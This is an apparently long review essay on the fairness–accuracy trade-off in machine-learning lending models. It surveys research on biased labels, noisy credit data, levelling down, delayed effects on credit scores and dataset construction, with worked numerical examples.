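Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, complain that researchers cite label bias as a reason to build fair models and then ignore it when they measure accuracy. Their main assumption is "we're all equal", meaning that the true label is statistically independent of the group. Since nobody has the true labels for most real datasets, they simulated them. In one experiment they treated the reoffending labels in COMPAS as the truth, sampled the test data so that both groups had the same reoffending rate, and added artificial errors to the labels. They trained several classifiers on the faulty labels and scored them with F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

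The fairer classifiers sometimes scored worse than an ordinary one against the faulty labels, but they scored better against the true labels, and their lead grew as the errors became more common. When Wick and colleagues kept the real difference between the groups in COMPAS, fairness at first lowered accuracy even against the true labels and raised it only after they had added enough errors, which is consistent with the table above.

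Wick and colleagues admit that the argument can look circular, because it assumes that the truth is fair and then finds that fairness brings a model closer to the truth. They answer that a random classifier is also fair, so a fairer model need not be more accurate. Reviewers for the NeurIPS 2019 conference accepted the paper for its ideas, although they found the experiments weak.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness constraint can correct for random errors in training data. They assume that the best possible classifier accepts the same share of both groups and is wrong at the same rate, η, in each. Group A's data are correct and unlimited. In group B, some randomly chosen people with positive labels are missing from the data or mislabeled as negative. If the group sizes and noise meet a certain condition, a lender that trains the most accurate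 classifier it can on the biased data, subject to a zero equal opportunity gap, gets the best classifier on the true data.

Equal opportunity applies only to people with a recorded positive label. Because the errors are random, the people in B who keep that label are a representative sample of all B's positives. The best classifier therefore still accepts the same share of them as it does of the positives in A, so it satisfies the constraint. Refusing everyone in B may look accurate on the biased data, but under the constraint the lender would then have to refuse everyone in A as well.

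For missing positives the condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0,

where r is B's share of the population and β is the share of B's positives that remain in the data. The first term is the accuracy that refusing everyone would lose in A. The second is the same quantity for B, and it is negative when too few positives remain. With η and β both equal to one third, the bracket for B is 2/9 − 3/9, so an unconstrained model refuses all of B. If B makes up a third of the population, the whole expression is 5/27, and the constrained model recovers the best classifier.

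Other remedies work less widely. The table shows which of them recover the best classifier when the necessary conditions hold.

| Remedy | B's positives missing | B's positives mislabelled | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Extra weight on B's positives | Yes | Yes | No |

The 200-person example shows why equalized odds fails when labels are wrong. The perfect model accepts none of the 40 people in A with a negative label, but it accepts 20 of the 60 in B. Measured against the recorded labels, its false positive rates differ by 33 points, so equalized odds rules it out.

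Demographic parity fails when people are missing from the data. Suppose that half of each group is qualified, but half of B's qualified people are missing. A perfect classifier then accepts half of A but only a third of the people left in B, and forcing the rates to match makes it accept unqualified people. Blum and Stangl write that parity has similar limitations when labels are wrong. That seems too pessimistic, because wrong labels don't change whom a perfect classifier accepts. If B's qualified people were mislabeled instead of missing, it would still accept half of each group and so satisfy parity.

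In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues simulated missing people by making positive examples from the disadvantaged group rarer in the training data. Two methods that enforced fairness on those data overcompensated and favoured that group. One of them was reweighing, which gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and label. A third method enforced parity on a separate, unlabelled sample and kept the selection rates nearly equal, but that sample was free of the bias by design, and a lender may not have one like it. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines these experiments and concludes instead that reweighing does address selection bias, though not wrong labels.

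*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends Blum and Stangl's theorem to any data distribution. The extension still requires that the most accurate classifier on the true data already be fair, which is disputed for most real datasets.

A better test needs a dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. *ABCFair* (2024) uses one, called SchoolPerformance, to compare several fairness methods trained on the biased labels. Averaged over five random splits, the results on biased test labels showed the usual trade-off. On the unbiased labels, accuracy rose with fairness, and the methods with the best trade-offs on the biased labels did worse. This is stronger evidence than a simulation with invented errors because it shows that a ranking of methods can reverse when the labels improve. However, it covers only one dataset, about schools, and a lender can't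 infer from it that its own default records are wrong.

### Features that predict worse for one group

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume that every label is correct. In their account the trade-off arises because the features are noisier for the disadvantaged group, so that its qualified and unqualified members are harder to tell apart. They measure how separable the two are by the Chernoff information,

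C(P₀, P₁) = −min over u between 0 and 1 of log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u,

where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the features among unqualified and qualified people. A larger value means that the best classifier can make fewer errors. If the value is lower for one group, they show, the most accurate classifiers for the two groups don't satisfy equal opportunity, as judged by the same kind of approximation to the error rates.

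Their example uses exam scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4. The Chernoff information is 2 for the advantaged group and 1.125 for the disadvantaged group. If half of each group is qualified, the best cut-off for the advantaged group is 2. At that cut-off, the lender refuses 2.3% of the group's qualified people and accuracy is 97.7%. The next table gives the error rates for the disadvantaged group, including the rates if the lender can collect a second test score on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2.

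| Information and policy | Qualified people refused | Unqualified people accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, most accurate | 6.7% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| One score, equal opportunity | 2.3% | 15.9% | 90.9% |
| Two scores, most accurate | 5.7% | 5.7% | 94.3% |
| Two scores, equal opportunity | 2.3% | 12.3% | 92.7% |

Equal opportunity lowers the group's accuracy by 2.4 points with one score and by 1.6 points with two. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature makes a group more separable exactly when it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack.

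Dutta and colleagues also prove that "ideal" distributions always exist on which the fair classifier is the most accurate one, and they note that these distributions are not unique. This theorem supports the view less than it may seem to, because it shows that such distributions can be constructed but gives no reason to think that any of them describes the real population. In the example, the ideal data are an odd picture of a world without disadvantage, since they lower the average score of the disadvantaged group's unqualified people from 1 to 0 and leave the scores of its qualified people unchanged.

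In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) propose a way to separate discrimination that comes from the data from discrimination that comes from the algorithm. Aleatoric discrimination is inherent in the data distribution. They measure it with a Pareto front, which gives the highest accuracy any classifier could reach under each fairness limit with perfect knowledge of that distribution. Epistemic discrimination is the distance between an actual model and this front. Their algorithm estimates the front from above, and any trained model gives a lower bound.

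On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, the best existing methods came close to the estimated limit for equalized odds. Wang and colleagues conclude that new algorithms for such datasets bring diminishing returns. They trained and tested on the same data to remove sampling error, so the result doesn't show how close the methods would come to the limit on new people. The limit also assumes the labels are correct and applies only to the features used. On Adult, these were six columns, most of them grouped into coarse categories.

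They then deliberately erased each feature with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70% for women in Adult and Black defendants in COMPAS, and 10% for everyone else. They replaced each missing value with the feature's most common value. As more of one group's data disappeared, both the estimated front and the curve for Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method fell, because no fairness algorithm can restore information that the features no longer contain.

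Real credit files have this kind of weakness. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million US consumers to data on their mortgages, incomes and likely ethnicity. They tested how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among mortgage applicants. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults, and R², the share of the variation in default risk that the score explains.

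| Group | AUC, compared with other applicants | R², compared with other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minorities | 7% lower | 18% lower |
| Lowest quarter by income | 9% lower | 16% lower |

Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 variables from the credit reports, to test whether the scoring model caused the difference in accuracy between groups. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the smaller groups more weight narrowed the difference much, but features of the credit files, such as short histories, few accounts and past defaults, explained about half of it.

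They then built a model of a mortgage lender's decisions and estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that of other applicants. Making the scores equally precise in the simulation cut the disparity in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people whose loans would have been efficient all along. For those applicants, better data both improved accuracy and narrowed the gap. However, the simulation kept the groups' different default risks, and about half of the disparity remained.

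Better models may still improve predictions for borrowers with low-quality credit data. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a standard credit score with their own machine-learning model of default. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it performed better on low-quality data. This is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's finding, since a model can become more accurate for a group and still be less accurate for that group than for everyone else. But it suggests that some of the noise comes from the scores lenders use now.

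### Outcomes known only for approved applicants

A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, which researchers call the selective labels problem. German Credit contains only loans that the bank granted, and Default contains only people who already had a credit card. A Pareto front drawn from either dataset therefore describes only people whom a bank had already approved.

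The filter can distort a comparison between groups in either direction. Suppose that 60 of B's 100 applicants would repay, a true rate of 60%, and the bank refuses 30 of the 100. If 20 of those 30 would have repaid, the data contain 40 repayers among 70 borrowers, or 57%. If only 5 would have repaid, the data contain 55 repayers among 70, or 79%. A bank with any skill at choosing borrowers is closer to the second case, where the data make B look safer than it is. Selective labels are therefore a reason to distrust a measured trade-off, but the true one is not necessarily smaller.

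Blattner and Nelson used two methods to estimate how refused mortgage applicants would have repaid. More than 90% of the applicants in their data had some other kind of credit, so they checked whether those who were refused fell at least 90 days behind on credit cards, car loans or home-equity loans within two years. They also looked at the extra mortgages that US banks approve shortly before regulatory examiners assess how well they serve their local communities, because these show how people just below the usual approval threshold repay. In an article republished by Stanford's business school, Blattner suggests the more direct method of lending to some people with relatively low scores to see who repays.

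### Negligible costs in public programmes

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) looked for the trade-off in four settings where a programme can help only a limited number of cases.

| Setting | Cases to select | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail | White and non-white people |
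| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Buildings likely to have serious violations | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |
| School support in El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students old for their grade and others |
| Crowdfunding for US classrooms | 1,000 projects at risk of missing their target | Schools with more and less poverty |

The first three came from work with government agencies, and the fourth used public data. Accuracy here means precision, the share of selected cases that turn out to have the predicted need. Fairness means equal recall (the true positive rate) across groups. Rodolfa and colleagues trained a wide range of models on past data, chose group-specific thresholds that equalised recall in one period, and tested them on the next.

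Before the adjustment, recall differed greatly between groups. In the jail programme, the chosen models were 1.4 to 2 times as likely to find a white person who would return to jail as a Black person who would. After the adjustment, the ratio was close to one. Precision changed by less than one percentage point in every setting, which in the jail programme means fewer than five people out of 500. None of the changes was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). The lack of significance alone doesn't rule out a small loss, but the differences were too small to matter much in practice.

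This result shows that the loss of accuracy from fairness constraints can be negligible even when accuracy is measured against recorded labels. It isn't evidence that faulty data cause the loss elsewhere, because Rodolfa and colleagues corrected no labels. It fits the case for group thresholds at least as well as the case that faulty data create the trade-off. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small losses. With few places to fill, the cut-off is high in the score range, where many people on both sides of it have a real need, so small shifts in the thresholds are enough. The features may also have predicted about equally well for each group. The first reason implies that a lender that accepts most of its applicants should expect larger losses, because its cut-off is much lower.

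### Whether Adult and Default are mislabelled

The label in Adult is a person's reported income, and the label in Default is whether a customer missed a payment. Women in the Adult data may have earned less because employers discriminated against them, but the label would still correctly record what they earned. The label is wrong only if it stands for something else, such as ability or creditworthiness, and then somebody has to show how far the label differs from that quality and for whom.

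The 200-person example suggests that parity would beat a perfect copy of Adult's records only if more than half of the 20-point difference between women's and men's base rates were due to wrong labels. If the men's labels are right, this would require that more than one in nine of the women listed as earning $50,000 or less really earned more. On Default the recorded difference between the sexes is only 3 points, so wrong labels could explain very little.

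Better features would reduce the accuracy lost in meeting equal opportunity, but not demographic parity. As a model approaches perfect prediction, its equal opportunity gap approaches zero, and so does the accuracy lost by closing it. The demographic parity gap approaches the difference in base rates between groups. On Adult, a lender with perfect features would predict far more accurately than any real model does, but would lose more accuracy by reaching parity than Liu and Vicente's logistic regression did. Correcting the data can't remove that loss if the difference in outcomes is real.

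## The case that a parity gap does not measure harm

A parity gap measures differences in a lender's decisions, not how those decisions affect applicants. When the data are correct and narrowing the gap lowers accuracy, a lender might accept that loss if it left people in the disadvantaged group better off, but a smaller gap does not show that it did. In the worked example with two groups of 100 loan applicants, the lender closes the demographic parity gap by approving the 30 people in group B who have a score of 0.4. On average, 12 of them repay and 18 default.

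Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, assume in their lending example that a loan helps borrowers who can repay on time and harms those who will default. If so, the 30 approvals that close the gap harm more people than they help.

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, say that research on the trade-off rests on value judgements researchers rarely state. One is that fairness means making some rate equal across groups. Another is that only immediate effects matter. For instance, Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that policymakers want the greatest immediate benefit, so their analysis of bail leaves out whether detaining someone makes a later arrest more likely.

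Cooper and Abrams also object to drawing a trade-off at all. The same kind of chart shows that a factory with a fixed amount of steel must build fewer cars to build more planes, and they think that using it for accuracy and fairness assumes from the start that the two conflict. This objection goes too far, because a Pareto front shrinks to a single point whenever one model is best on both objectives. Their doubts about what the fairness axis measures are harder to answer.

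### Levelling down

To apply the five-to-one ratio of German Credit's cost matrix to the worked example, suppose that each repayer earns the lender 1 unit and each defaulter costs it 5. The expected profit on an applicant with score p is then

p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5,

which is positive only if p is above 5/6. The lender gains 0.4 on each person with a score of 0.9 and loses 0.8 on each person with a score of 0.7, so it accepts only the top bin. That leaves a gap of 20 points, which it can close in two ways.

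| Policy | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Demographic parity gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top bin in both groups | 30 | 10 | 20 points | 16 |
| Refuse 20 people in A's top bin | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Accept B's 0.7 bin | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The cheaper way to close the gap is to refuse 20 good applicants from A, 18 of whom would have repaid. Nobody in B gains anything. This policy dominates the one that raises approvals in B, since it has the same gap and more profit, so a method that deletes dominated models would discard the only option that gives anyone in B a new loan. The same is true of partial steps toward parity, because each refusal in A costs 0.4 and each extra approval in B costs 0.8. The whole front therefore consists of refusals in A. It could show a decision-maker that parity halves the profit, but not that parity gives nobody a new loan.

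Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that some levelling down is the normal result of maximising accuracy under an equality constraint. Changing the decisions the model is least sure about loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some of these. The most accurate way to equalise a rate is therefore to lower it in one group while raising it in the other. Raising the worse-off group's rate all the way to the other group's would mean changing decisions the model is more confident about, which would lose more accuracy.

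The threshold formula that Sakata and Fukuchi use has this property, and it moves the smaller group's cut-off further. On Adult, where about two thirds of the people are men, the men's cut-off would rise half as far as the women's falls. In the worked example, A's cut-off could rise from 0.5 to 0.6 without anybody losing a loan only because nobody in A scored between those values.

Mittelstadt and colleagues checked this with two popular software packages. They ran Fairlearn's introductory example on Adult, using the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues with somewhat deeper decision trees than the original code. They equalised selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the rate rose for the group where it had been lower and fell for the other group. Reweighing German Credit with IBM's AI Fairness 360 had the same effect, though that dataset's record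 of sex is unreliable.

These runs are milder than the case of the cautious lender, because one group did gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues still call the other group's loss levelling down, because it did nothing to produce that gain. Whether one group's loss helps the other depends on the setting. If a lender has a fixed sum to lend, refusing someone in A frees money for someone in B. Otherwise, the refusal only makes the groups' numbers match. In their example, a cancer screening programme that misses more cancers among white patients does not find any more among Black patients.

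They accept that levelling down can sometimes serve a purpose. Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences during a dispute over same-sex marriage, which added to the pressure for equal rights. A college might cut an extravagant men's sports budget because it can't afford the same for women. But levelling down needs a justification specific to each case, and developers who enforce a parity constraint seldom give one. The usual reports don't help, because they give the difference between two groups' rates but not the rates themselves.

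They propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. If the cautious lender had to accept at least 30% of each group, it would approve B's 0.7 bin and change nothing for A. This rules out levelling down, but a minimum selection rate still only counts decisions. With a minimum of 60%, the lender would again give loans to the 18 people in B's 0.4 bin who default.

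### Effects on later credit scores

Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model what a loan does to the borrower's credit score. Someone who repays gains g points and someone who defaults loses l points. If a lender accepts a person whose probability of repaying is p, the expected change is

p × g − (1 − p) × l,

and for a refused applicant it is zero. Averaging over everyone in a group gives the change in the group's average score. Another loan raises that average only if the borrower's p is above l / (g + l).

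Suppose that repaying adds 50 points and defaulting takes away 100, so that the borrower's break-even probability is two thirds. Then a loan is worth 35 points on average to someone in the 0.9 bin and 5 points to someone in the 0.7 bin, and it costs someone in the 0.4 bin 40 points. For group B this gives:

| People accepted in B | Expected to repay | Expected to default | Change in B's average score |
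|---|---|---|---|
| Top bin | 9 | 1 | +3.5 |
| Top two bins | 23 | 7 | +4.5 |
| Also half of the 0.4 bin | 29 | 16 | −1.5 |
| Also all of the 0.4 bin | 35 | 25 | −7.5 |

As the lender accepts more of the group, starting with the best applicants, the group's average gain first rises and then falls. In group B, it peaks at a selection rate of 30% and returns to zero by about 41%. Liu, Dean and colleagues say a fairness constraint causes relative harm when a group gains less than it would under an unconstrained lender, and active harm when the group's average gain is negative.

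A lender who cares only about accuracy already accepts B's top two bins, which gives the group its largest possible gain, 4.5 points. Every further approval in B makes the group worse off. Full parity turns that gain into a loss of 7.5 points, and even the four-fifths rule, which adds 18 approvals from the 0.4 bin, produces a loss of 2.7.

The cautious lender starts below the peak, with 10% of B accepted. If it reaches parity by approving B's 0.7 bin, the group's average gain rises from 3.5 points to 4.5. By this measure, lending more to a group helps it when the lender's break-even probability (here 5/6) is above the borrower's (here 2/3), provided the lender approves no one whose repayment probability is below the borrower's break-even. But the lender's cheapest way to reach parity is to refuse people in A, which leaves B's average gain at 3.5 and cuts A's from 10.5 to 3.5.

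The model covers a single round of lending and leaves out what people do with the money, which may matter more to them than their score. It also assumes the repayment probabilities are correct, so the case against parity is weakest where the data about the disadvantaged group are worst. If noisy credit files or biased labels hid that 70% of the people in B's 0.4 bin would repay, loans to those 30 people would raise their scores by 5 points each on average.

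### When the measure becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Weerts and colleagues apply this to fairness by asking when equal rates across groups would mean a fair distribution of benefits, and then whether enforcing equal rates would produce that distribution.

They find that demographic parity depends on three demanding assumptions: the groups have the same innate potential, unjust circumstances caused the difference between them, and a positive decision benefits everyone who receives it. An invitation to a job interview may meet the last condition if all the candidates are qualified, but a loan or a treatment with severe side effects doesn't. If poor access to good food has made one group more prone to a disease, parity would require doctors to treat fewer of its members than are likely to be ill.

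Equalized odds depends on who would repay, so it does better on this point. Weerts and colleagues think it could be justified in lending if, for example, injustice had raised women's default rate and the lender decided to be more lenient with them. But the usual algorithms choose thresholds to maximise accuracy, without accounting for what an applicant gains or loses.

Equalizing error rates can make both groups worse off. In the worked example, the most accurate equalized odds policy takes loans away from about 13 people in A and gives loans to about 8 people in B's 0.4 bin. With the score changes assumed above, A's average gain falls from 12 points to about 11.4, and B's falls from 4.5 to about 1.3.

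Weerts and colleagues also object to the lottery because two identical applicants can get different decisions, and nothing limits the range of scores the lottery can cover. When a model predicts less well for one group throughout, the lottery amounts to levelling down. Hardt and colleagues' argument that the lost accuracy encourages better data collection may be right about the lender, but the people who lose their loans in the meantime have no say in what data the lender collects.

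### Preferring the less likely successes

A constraint can also affect which members of a group the lender accepts. *Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) defines a model as cherry-picking if it can accept one person while refusing another in the same group who is more likely to succeed. The paper shows that cherry-picking can be the best solution to an honestly stated problem, although researchers had mostly treated it as a trick that a malicious developer might use.

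In one example, a college must equalise precision, the share of admitted students who do well, between men and women. Precision is higher among the women it admits. To close the gap, the college could lower the cut-off for women and admit many more of them, or admit a few women who will clearly drop out.

The same choice can arise in lending. Suppose a lender has a fixed policy in A of accepting the top two bins, and 80% of those borrowers repay. In B it accepts only the top bin, where 90% repay, and it must now lower that rate to 80%. The profit is again 1 for each borrower who repays and −5 for each one who defaults.

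| Change in B | People accepted in B | Profit on B |
|---|---|---|
| Add people from the 0.7 bin | 20 | −4 |
| Add people from the 0.1 bin | 11.4 on average | −2.3 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |

One or two loans to very bad applicants affect precision as much as ten loans to fairly good ones, and they lose the lender less money. Refusing everyone in group B costs even less, because any set of loans with an 80% repayment rate loses money when the break-even rate is 83%. Favier and Calders reach the same result for this kind of profit function. They also prove that under some other performance measures, every optimal model must cherry-pick.

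The theorem applies only to fairness measures that compare the groups on a "strict" performance measure, one that always improves when a model gets more cases of one kind right without getting fewer of the other right. Precision and accuracy are both strict. For the demographic parity gap, the equal opportunity gap and the gap in false positive rates, Favier and Calders prove the opposite, that some optimal model never cherry-picks, however one scores performance. Most published fronts on Adult, Default and Bank use one of these gaps or a surrogate for it. The exception is equalized odds, where a lottery between two cut-offs can accept one person and refuse another with a higher score.

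The theorem also shows only that bad cases exist. Favier and Calders expect them to be fairly common, because the proof requires little more than a minority for which the model predicts less well, but they don't estimate how often such cases occur. They advise building scores that match real probabilities, then deciding on fairness openly. They warn that scores trained for fairness may already rank people within a group wrongly. If so, a cut-off that looks sensible would cherry-pick without anyone noticing.

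Wilms and Heitz found an extreme form of the problem in a synthetic population. Its two equally large groups have average success probabilities of 45% and 62.5%. The decision-maker gains 1 from accepting someone who succeeds and loses 0.5 from accepting someone who fails, so without a fairness objective it accepts everyone whose probability of success is above one third. An accepted person gains 1 by succeeding and loses 1 by failing. Wilms and Heitz measured unfairness as the difference between the groups' average benefit and compared four million pairs of cut-offs.

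When the gap was measured in selection rates, every point on the front used ordinary cut-offs. With the difference in benefit as the measure, ordinary cut-offs were best only while the gap was above 0.18. Below that, the rules on the front set an upper limit for the group with better prospects, so the decision-maker accepts people below the cut-off and refuses those above it.

A short calculation explains why. If λ is the size of the penalty on the gap, the best rule accepts someone in the better-off group when

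1.5p − 0.5 − λ(2p − 1) > 0.

The first part, 1.5p − 0.5, is the decision-maker's expected gain. The bracket is the person's own expected benefit, which counts against them because it widens the gap. With no penalty, the cut-off for p is one third. For λ between 0.5 and 1, the condition holds for every p, so the rule accepts the whole group, including people who will probably be worse off for it. As λ rises above 1, people with p close to 1 are the first to fail the condition, because they have the most to gain and refusing them narrows the gap fastest.

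Wilms and Heitz note that these payoffs could describe a treatment that saves patients who have a disease and harms those who don't. The rule would then withhold treatment from the patients most likely to need it.

### Welfare as the fairness objective

One way to answer the critics is to have the fairness axis measure the level of welfare of the people affected. Measuring the gap in welfare between groups is not enough, because the gap also closes when the better-off group is made worse off, as the synthetic population shows. The theorem of Wilms and Heitz also covers objectives based on welfare levels, such as the average welfare of the worst-off group, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls, or a total that gives the worse-off group extra weight.

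Take the worst-off group's average as the objective in the synthetic population. The penalty becomes a bonus for benefits to that group, and the rule there is to accept a person when 1.5p − 0.5 + λ(2p − 1) is positive. Both parts grow with p, so the rule never prefers the less likely success. The change also removes levelling down from the cautious lender's front:

| Policy | Profit | A's average score change | B's average score change |
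|---|---|---|---|
| Top bin in both groups | 16 | +10.5 | +3.5 |
| Refuse 20 people in A's top bin | 8 | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| Accept B's 0.7 bin | 0 | +10.5 | +4.5 |

The first policy now dominates the second, because it earns more and leaves the worst-off group equally well off. The third policy, which was not on the parity front, is an end point of the new front. For the lender who cares only about accuracy, the front is a single point, because the lender's starting policy already gives B the highest average B can have. The same policy is therefore best for both accuracy and fairness, a possibility Cooper and Abrams raise.

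But the answers depend on the numbers chosen for harm and benefit. If a default took 150 points off a credit score instead of 100, a loan would lower scores in the 0.7 bin by 10 points on average, and approving people in that bin would make B worse off. Adult, Default, Bank and German Credit can't be used to estimate such numbers, because none of them records what happens to people after the decision. Cooper and Abrams recommend stating assumptions like these and then varying them to see whether the conclusion changes. A group average also hides losses within the group. When the cautious lender approves B's 0.7 bin, B's average score rises even though six of the 20 new borrowers default.

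### A separate loss for each group

Another reply keeps prediction error as the measure but gives each group its own objective. A model is then on the front if no other model predicts better for one group without predicting worse for another. Minimax fairness picks the model whose highest group error is lowest, but on its own this still allows some needless harm. In the worked example, the most accurate policy makes wrong predictions for 22% of group A and 23% of group B. B's error rate can't go any lower, so the lender could make one more mistake in A without changing the maximum. Minimax Pareto fairness rules this out by also requiring the model to be on the front of group losses.

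Tanji and colleagues, who found that fairness penalties can push a model off this front, propose a method that stays on it while pursuing whichever fairness measure the user prefers. It solves two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem trains a model to minimise

w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … ,

where Fᵢ is the average loss in group i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Under mild conditions, any such model is on the front. The outer problem adjusts the weights to make the chosen fairness measure as good as possible. The weights may depend on the group but not on the label, so reweighing, which uses both, lacks this guarantee. In experiments on real datasets with seven fairness measures, the method improved the chosen measure compared with minimax fairness and with balanced sampling, and did not reduce accuracy on test data.

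This rules out making predictions worse for one group when no other group's predictions improve, but it may do little to reduce a parity gap. A lender that can use a separate cut-off for each group can minimise both groups' errors at once, as the most accurate policy in the worked example does. The front of group losses is then a single point, with a demographic parity gap of 30 percentage points, so the outer problem has only one possible solution. The weights matter only when the model is too limited to minimise both groups' errors at once, for example when one set of coefficients has to serve both.

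A group's loss also doesn't measure its welfare, because ordinary loss functions don't account for the different effects of refusing someone who would have repaid a loan and approving someone who defaults. No choice of weights can reduce group B's error below what the available features allow. Reducing it further requires more information about B, and Cooper and Abrams object to treating the collection of that information as harmless. They argue that collecting data is a form of surveillance, and that the groups that would have to supply more are often those already watched most closely. They suggest asking how much extra surveillance a given gain in fairness would justify, and whether a few well-chosen features would be enough.

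## How far the front depends on how the dataset was built

A front drawn from Adult or Bank depends partly on choices made by the people who built the dataset, such as where to set an income cut-off, which records to leave out and which ages to group together. All four views assume that the front still describes some real population. If other reasonable choices produce a very different curve, an accuracy loss of 1.5 points on Adult may mostly reflect how that dataset was built.

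### The $50,000 cut-off

Adult records only whether each person's income was above $50,000, so researchers couldn't try other cut-offs until Ding, Hardt and colleagues rebuilt the dataset in *Retiring Adult* (2021). The UCI documentation gives the source only as the 1994 census database, which could mean several surveys. Ding and colleagues traced it to an annual supplement of the Current Population Survey. They compared each column in Adult with more than 400 candidate columns and normally accepted a match only if every row of Adult had an exact counterpart. Their version covers 49,531 people, about 700 more than the original, and includes each person's income in dollars.

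The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, so the $50,000 threshold was high. It was the 76th percentile of individual income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. The next table lists these percentiles alongside the accuracy of an ordinary logistic regression on Adult.

| Group | Accuracy of always predicting a low income | Accuracy of logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | about 76% | 85% |
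| Black people | about 88% | 91.4% |
| Women | about 89% | 92.7% |

Models often predict worse for historically disadvantaged groups. On Adult they appear to predict better for women and Black people, but only because so few of them earned more than $50,000. For women, the logistic regression is less than four percentage points more accurate than guessing that none of them earned that much.

Ding and colleagues then varied the cut-off from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each value they trained a gradient boosting model and applied three methods for reaching demographic parity: learned fair representations, the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, and group-specific thresholds. Demographic parity lowered accuracy considerably more near $25,000 than near $50,000, and so did equal opportunity.

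The income cut-off affects the front partly by changing the difference in base rates between two groups. That difference is zero at very high cut-offs, which nobody exceeds, and at a cut-off of zero, which everyone with an income exceeds, and it peaks somewhere in between. The cut-off also changes the lowest accuracy on the front, since a constant prediction is right about 76% of the time at $50,000 but only about half the time near the median, so a model with a cut-off near the median has more accuracy to lose. Tuning may also have contributed, since Ding and colleagues chose the settings for gradient boosting and learned fair representations at $50,000.

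The conflict between fairness measures also depends on the cut-off. When the reductions method enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity gap grew steadily as the cut-off rose. A paper that reports how compatible the two measures are on Adult therefore covers only one cut-off.

Liu and Vicente thus measured their loss of about 1.5 points at a cut-off where parity lowers accuracy comparatively little. With a cut-off near the median, they would probably have found a larger loss on the same people with the same features.

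### Whom the filters leave out

ACS Income keeps the $50,000 cut-off but covers only people over 16 who usually worked at least an hour a week and had an income of at least $100. In *Smallset Timelines*, Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues (2022) tried dropping the work and income conditions, arguing that people who didn't work or who lost money are still valid cases for an income prediction.

In the 2015 data for California, loosening the filters raised the sample from 187,475 people to 299,619. The share of women with incomes above the $36,000 cut-off fell from 43.8% under the standard filters to 29.4% under the looser ones. These percentages imply that only one in ten of the about 65,500 women added had an income above that cut-off.

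Lucchesi and colleagues trained a logistic regression under four combinations of filter and cut-off in each of three states. The demographic parity gap between men and women differed significantly between the combinations in California, but not in Connecticut or Utah. Moving the cut-off away from $50,000 changed the equal opportunity gap significantly in Utah, but hardly at all in Connecticut. Testing these choices only in Connecticut would therefore miss the effects found in the other two states.

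### Other states and other years

The American Community Survey covers every state each year, so Ding and colleagues could run the same experiment in each one. They trained a gradient boosting model on ACS Income and then set group-specific thresholds for demographic parity. Accuracy fell by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others. Learned fair representations narrowed the gap between groups by 10 points in some states and by almost nothing in others.

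They also tested models trained in one state on data from the other 49. Accuracy and the parity gap between racial groups could each rise or fall, and models with no gap in their training state often had one in other states. The theory of thresholds would lead us to expect this, because a pair of cut-offs equalises selection rates only for the score distributions it was fitted to, and those distributions differ from state to state.

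The year the data came from made less difference. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, but the parity gap stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness method. This is encouraging for a lender that retrains every few years, although the economy grew steadily over those four years, which made the test easy.

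Even for a single year and country, someone has to decide where to apply the constraint:

| Model | Accuracy, one national model | Gap between white and Black people | Accuracy, one model per state | Gap between white and Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Thresholds for parity | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | 0.6 points, reversed |

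Parity lowers accuracy by about 2.5 points for both the national model and the state models, but the state models are a point more accurate with or without it. They also give people of the same race different cut-offs in different states, which some would count as a new unfairness, and a chart of accuracy against the national gap can't show these differences.

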